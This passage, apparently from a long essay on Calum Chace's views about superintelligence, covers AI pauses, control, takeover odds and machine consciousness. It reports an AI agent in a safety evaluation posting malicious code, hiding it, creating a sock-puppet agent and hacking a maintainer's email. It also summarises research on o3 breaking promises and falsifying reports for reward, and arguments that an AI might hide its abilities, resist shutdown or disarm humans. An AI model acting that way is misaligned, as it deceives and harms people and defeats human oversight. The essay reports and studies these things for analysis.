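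Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, wants to go further. She was the guest on London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?*, most likely around the end of 2025. Her group proposes that nobody build powerful AI systems "until we know how to keep them safe", and the wider PauseAI movement has protested outside the offices of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The published notes give her position but none of Chace's replies. His views would pose the biggest problem for the condition in her proposal. FLI asked for a pause of months, but a pause that lasts until we know how to keep AI safe has no end date, and for someone as sceptical about alignment as Chace, it could easily amount to Cease.

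### How long a halt could last

Nearly all of Chace's objections to a halt get stronger the longer the halt lasts. One is that falling chip prices would put AGI within reach of North Korea or a rich criminal. Six months of cheaper chips would not do that, and Chace agreed in 2023 that such groups probably couldn't close the gap then, but over fifty years the objection is very strong. His case against a permanent ban therefore has little bearing on a pause of months or a few years. The best objection to a short pause is Domingos's, that it would end before anyone had achieved much.

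The practical case for a longer halt depends on hardware. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide. A government could set a limit on computation, require anyone planning a run above it to register in advance, and inspect the places with enough chips to break it. A reader commenting at Persuasion, an online magazine, quotes the claim that this would make an international ban on superintelligence enforceable, much as nuclear weapons are easier to control because the industry behind them can be traced. The reader calls the claim naive, arguing that superintelligence depends on finding the right learning algorithm and would need no more computing power than today's data centres have.

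Chace's projections for the growth of computing power allow a rough estimate of how long a limit on hardware would be useful. At the rate he projects, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $800,000 in ten years, $12,500 in twenty and $100 in thirty. Inspectors could probably find most of the organisations able to spend $100 million on a computing project. They would struggle to find most of those able to spend $800,000, and would have no chance of finding most of those able to spend $100. Better algorithms would shorten the period further.

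But computing gets cheaper because companies keep investing in better chips, and a treaty that restricted the most advanced chips as well as training runs could slow the decline in price. It would also make advanced AI harder to develop in secret, because a rogue group could no longer copy the latest methods from the leading laboratories. An effective halt of ten or even twenty years therefore seems possible if the US and China both want it, though that condition would be very hard to meet. Chace discusses a six-month pause and a permanent ban at length, but says much less about a halt of intermediate length, which could be long enough to be useful and short enough to enforce.

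Precedents support the shorter halt better than the permanent one. FLI points to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had suspended risky experiments agreed on rules for resuming them safely. It also cites human cloning, which societies have held back for much longer. Neither technology offered a company or an army an advantage close to the one Chace expects from a superior AI. An interview with Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, on the Clearer Thinking podcast covered the harder cases of nuclear and chemical weapons, and whether resignation is itself part of the danger. That question matters for Chace's earlier writing, because a government that believes a halt is impossible has no reason to negotiate one.

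### The laboratory pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, paused some of their work on advanced AI. This counts against the strictest version of Chace's old argument, because the companies held back despite competing closely. It also suggests that a laboratory can stop part of its work and continue the rest, so a halt needn't be the blanket ban that Chace feared.

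The pauses fall far short of the one FLI asked for in 2023, which would have included all key actors. Each company paused only its own work. Chace claimed that nobody would accept continuous failure, and a brief pause sets a leading company back too little to test that claim. A better test would be a company that stayed paused after the pause had caused it to fall behind.

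## Whether a superintelligence could be controlled or would choose to help us

If nobody stops the development of superintelligence, our survival depends on whether we can control it and, if we can't, on what it chooses to do with us. Chace used to think we could make it safe. In the balanced-approach essay, he called alignment (then "the Friendly AI challenge") a hard problem, but one that "we can and must solve" with the best minds and enough money. By 2023, in *The Four Cs*, he wished the people working on control well, but asked "How could an ant control a human?" and thought it implausible that we could constrain much smarter machines forever.

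The two essays don't quite contradict each other, because *The Four Cs* discusses only constraint, which is different from alignment. An aligned superintelligence has goals that fit ours, so it doesn't want to harm us, while a constrained one may have any goals, but we can prevent it from acting on them. Someone could consistently think that alignment is hard but possible and that constraint is hopeless.

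In the May 2023 podcast debate, Chace already doubted that permanent, provable alignment was achievable. In his July 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he grouped constraint and alignment under "Control" and called it impossible. He did change his mind about whether we could influence the outcome. He told the interviewer, Gus Docker, that until quite recently he had thought there was nothing at all we could do.

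Chace's ant analogy is a good argument against constraining a superintelligence but a poor one against aligning it. Ants didn't design humans, whereas we will design the first advanced AIs and can work on their goals before they surpass us. His better objection to alignment is that we usually don't know what we want.

One solution might be to build a superintelligence with no will of its own, which answers questions but pursues no goals. Chace and Wood discussed this in *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*, along with two difficulties. The first is that a machine with even a modest task acquires further goals that help it complete the task. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop you switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. The second is that somebody may give the machine a will, hoping to improve its performance.

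Another proposal is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro told Chace that this could make a superintelligence safe. Chace thinks it could work for an AI that runs a nuclear power station, but not for every process in the economy, including those we don't know we rely on. He told Docker that a superintelligence might be able to write so large a proof, but that by then it would be too late.

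### Catastrophe without malice

In Chace's Catastrophe scenario, a superintelligence might kill us by removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. It could do so out of dislike or fear, but indifference would be enough. Hardly anyone wishes chimpanzees harm, but people clear their forests because they want the land. In written answers about machine consciousness for a New York think tank, Chace makes the same point with an anthill in a builder's way.

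In *The Four Cs*, Chace illustrates a badly chosen goal with King Midas, who asked a god to make everything he touched turn to gold. The wish killed his family and made his food inedible, even though the god bore him no ill will and did exactly what he had asked.

A machine would not need to be conscious to be dangerous. A chess program can beat you without wanting to, and a more capable program could pursue a more dangerous goal in the same way. In *Catastrophe and consent* (2023), the podcast episode that followed *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*, Chace and Wood discussed the Boeing 737 Max, whose automated controls caused the deaths of everyone aboard two flights even though the software was not conscious, hostile or even intelligent.

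In a more recent case, an AI agent treated a person as an obstacle. In *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, in order to complete a challenge. To win over the project's maintainer, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. It also hacked the maintainer's email. This is far less serious than removing the oxygen, but here too the agent did not need to dislike the person it acted against.

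### Why Chace thinks Consent is likely

Consent, as Chace described it in 2023, requires only that a superintelligence decide we are harmless and of some value. Any help it gives us is a bonus.

The notes to *Catastrophe and consent* list "A reason to consider 'Consent' as the most likely outcome", but without the reason itself or the name of the host who offered it. Two years later Chace gave Docker his own reasons for thinking this outcome "quite a likely" one. He also said he was optimistic, a word he usually avoids.

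Chace's main reason is that we would be no threat. A machine clever enough to pass for human would also be clever enough to hide its abilities until we could no longer harm it. It also wouldn't need oxygen and could easily survive radiation, so it could use the rest of the universe and leave us one small planet. And it might like us, because we had created it, because there are eight or nine billion of us and we are interesting, and because we produce the data it wants.

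Chace considered two motives a superintelligence might still have for killing us. It might regard us as a virus, as Agent Smith does in *The Matrix*, or it might worry that we would build a rival. He thought both very unlikely.

In the interview he called this scenario "celebration", a name he and Wood had rejected in favour of "Consent" in 2023. "Consent" suits his reasons better, because a superintelligence that doesn't fear us or need our planet might leave us alone but would have no reason from that to cure ageing or end poverty. The abundance Chace hopes for depends on the superintelligence liking us, which is the least supported part of his case.

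### Why it might not spare us

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue the opposite in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. They hold that a very intelligent machine can have almost any goal. In *Orthogonality*, they imagine birds that evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. An alien with no interest in stones isn't mistaken about which numbers are correct. It has different goals, and more intelligence wouldn't make it care about nests. Likewise, a superintelligence could fully understand what we value without valuing it. Chace agreed with much of this when he wrote that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make a machine more civilised.

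*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* answers the hope that a superintelligence will find us interesting by arguing that it probably wouldn't value fascination at all. People learn about the world partly out of curiosity, but a machine could do the same work without it. The paper adds that a machine that did value fascination "probably has better options" than us.

*Instrumental Convergence* argues that very different goals give a machine some of the same reasons to act. On this view, a superintelligence would want to survive, because otherwise its goals would probably go unachieved. If it had any goal that it could always pursue further, it would also want more resources, and it would have the most if it didn't have to share the universe. It would therefore want to stop us from creating a rival, and it might have to act early because it couldn't control when we might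 create one.

This is a serious problem for Chace's main reason. He assumes that the machine can wait until it is invulnerable, but if another laboratory is a few months behind, waiting could be the riskier choice. He is also too quick to call the worry about rivals trivial, because people who have built one superintelligence can presumably build another. Still, fear of a rival gives the machine a reason to disarm us, but only sometimes a reason to exterminate us. If it is powerful enough, it could stop us from building another without killing anyone, for instance by taking control of the factories that make advanced chips.

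Chace's point about space is stronger. Earth is a tiny part of the universe, so even a slight concern for us might be enough to make a superintelligence leave it alone. But if it had no concern for us, it would have no reason to accept even that small loss, and it would start on Earth and build its first factories there.

Chace's confidence in Consent is also hard to reconcile with his case against doom, which is that we don't know what a superintelligence will want. If we don't, we can't know that it will be grateful to its creators or want our data. When he told Docker that he couldn't see why it would want to wipe us out, he was relying on what he could imagine, which he had warned others not to do.

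He can partly escape this, because his argument that we would be no threat applies whatever the machine's goals are. But that argument removes only fear as a motive for harming us, and the builder destroys the anthill without fearing it. Consent is possible, and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, but Chace's reasons don't justify calling it "quite likely". That judgment also reverses his earlier view that, other things being equal, bad outcomes were more likely.

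### What training has instilled so far

We can learn something about what future machines will want by studying what training does to present ones. Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

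Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

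The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, but only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed would score well. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the evidence was mixed for some kinds of task.

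The result comes from one training run of one model, without safety training, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. A tendency to chase high scores is also different from a desire to take over the world. The result matters for superintelligence mainly because it makes a machine's behaviour harder to check. If a machine behaves well because it expects a grade, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do when no grader has power over it.

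The same weakness would limit Conscium's first commercial product, which tests whether AI agents do what they should. Conscium questions the agents, checks whether they can choose and use the right tools, and runs them in simulations, such as one of a marketing agency launching a new drink. These tests could catch an incompetent agent but would miss the machine Chace describes, which hides its abilities until it is invulnerable.

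Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, warns about superintelligence itself. In Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In an interview published days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He thought it quite likely that we would lose control at some point during a rapid "intelligence explosion".

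These figures are one expert's judgement, and no experiment could yet confirm them. They make Chace's dates for superintelligence look late, but they don't support his claim that control is impossible. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence. That is frightening, but it leaves a reason to keep working on control, which we wouldn't have if control were impossible.

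The two men also disagree about what would count as a good outcome. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and nobody, not even the US president, can stop them. A takeover that humans consented to would also fit this definition. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he would consider it terrible even if everyone lived, because humans would no longer govern themselves. Chace expects a superintelligence to take over sooner or later, and hopes it will be kind. In his answers for the think tank, he says that humans have arguably never controlled their future in an organised or responsible way.

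### Merging with the machine

Even Chace doesn't much like the idea of living on as a tolerated species. He told Docker that it would be a bit demoralising to be stuck on this planet while a far greater intelligence had fun in the rest of the universe. He would prefer us to merge with the superintelligence, probably by uploading our minds. An upload would be a copy of a person's brain, running on a computer and detailed enough to think and remember as that person does. In *The Four Cs*, he writes that we would no longer be human, but would live as long as we wanted, with "unimaginable powers of understanding and enjoyment".

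In *Catastrophe and consent*, he and Wood distinguished two ways people might merge with a superintelligence. They might do so to keep control of it, which would require the technology for merging to be ready by the time superintelligence arrived. Or the superintelligence might consent to their survival and then allow them to merge with it.

The best-known objection is that the copy may not be you. Suppose a scanner copies your brain without damaging it and the copy wakes up in a computer. You would still be sitting in the scanner, and if somebody offered to kill you because you were now safely uploaded, you would probably refuse. If the scanner destroyed your brain as it worked, only the copy would remain, but it isn't obvious that you would have survived. Some philosophers reply that a gradual change would preserve the person, for example if surgeons replaced one brain cell at a time with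 an artificial one. Others say that a future person with your memories and character is all you should want from survival.

Chace doesn't take up this objection in *The Four Cs*. In the interview he said only that some people think merging may be impossible and others are certain it will be possible. His hope also depends on whether a computer can be conscious, and he calls himself agnostic about that. If it can't, merging would kill you and leave an upload that talked and acted like you but felt nothing.

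### Whether a conscious AI would be safer

Conscium studies this question. Its other founders include Daniel Hulme, the chief AI officer of the advertising group WPP. Conscium wants experts to agree on markers that would show whether a machine is conscious, and wants a public debate about whether anyone should build a conscious one. It also experiments with AI agents that have many conflicting goals. According to one theory, consciousness arises in animals because they must balance needs such as water, food, warmth and company.

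In September 2026, Chace discussed with Friedenberg how a self-aware AI might act differently. The published description of the interview doesn't give his answer, but in his answers for the think tank he says he thinks a conscious superintelligence would be safer. This is because it would know from its own experience what we mean when we say that we are conscious and that this gives us moral value, while one without consciousness would understand the claim only abstractly. He told Docker that he had found a similar argument from the AI researcher Joscha Bach quite convincing. For the first time in a while, he saw something people could do to make a good outcome more likely.

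Like Chace, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano considers conscious AI likely to be safer than "zombie AI", which would be intelligent but feel nothing, according to the notes to PRISM's *Exploring Machine Consciousness*. The publisher's description of Chace and Lappas (2026), in *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness*, a collection they edited, is more cautious. It states that superintelligence's effect on humanity may depend significantly on whether it is conscious, but not which would be better.

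But knowing what suffering is like doesn't make anyone care about the suffering of others. Humans are conscious, yet most people who eat pork do so without doubting that pigs can feel pain. The chimpanzees in Chace's example also owe their position to humans. He admits that a conscious superintelligence might despise us all the more, or might consider consciousness a curse and remove ours as a kindness. Consciousness might make compassion possible, but Chace would also need a reason to expect the machine to be compassionate.

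It would also be hard to know whether the attempt had succeeded. Until experts agree on better markers, Chace would rely on a long version of the Turing Test, in which a machine must convince expert judges over days of conversation that it is conscious. But a model that had learned to give graders what they want might pass without feeling anything.

Making AI conscious for our own protection would put the machines at risk. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), a paper that Conscium organised, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and Conscium's Theodoros Lappas warn that people might create large numbers of conscious systems and cause them to suffer. Chace shares this worry. He says that "mind crime", Nick Bostrom's term for imprisoning, hurting or killing such minds, could become the worst atrocity humans have ever committed. He thinks nobody should make AI conscious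 for our protection until a large part of humanity, probably a majority, agrees.

The companies that build AI have little reason to try to make it conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess, in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, is that a superintelligence doesn't need subjective experience. If they are right, a laboratory could win the race to build a superintelligence without making it conscious. Chace himself points out that nobody could make money from conscious AIs, because "that's called slavery".
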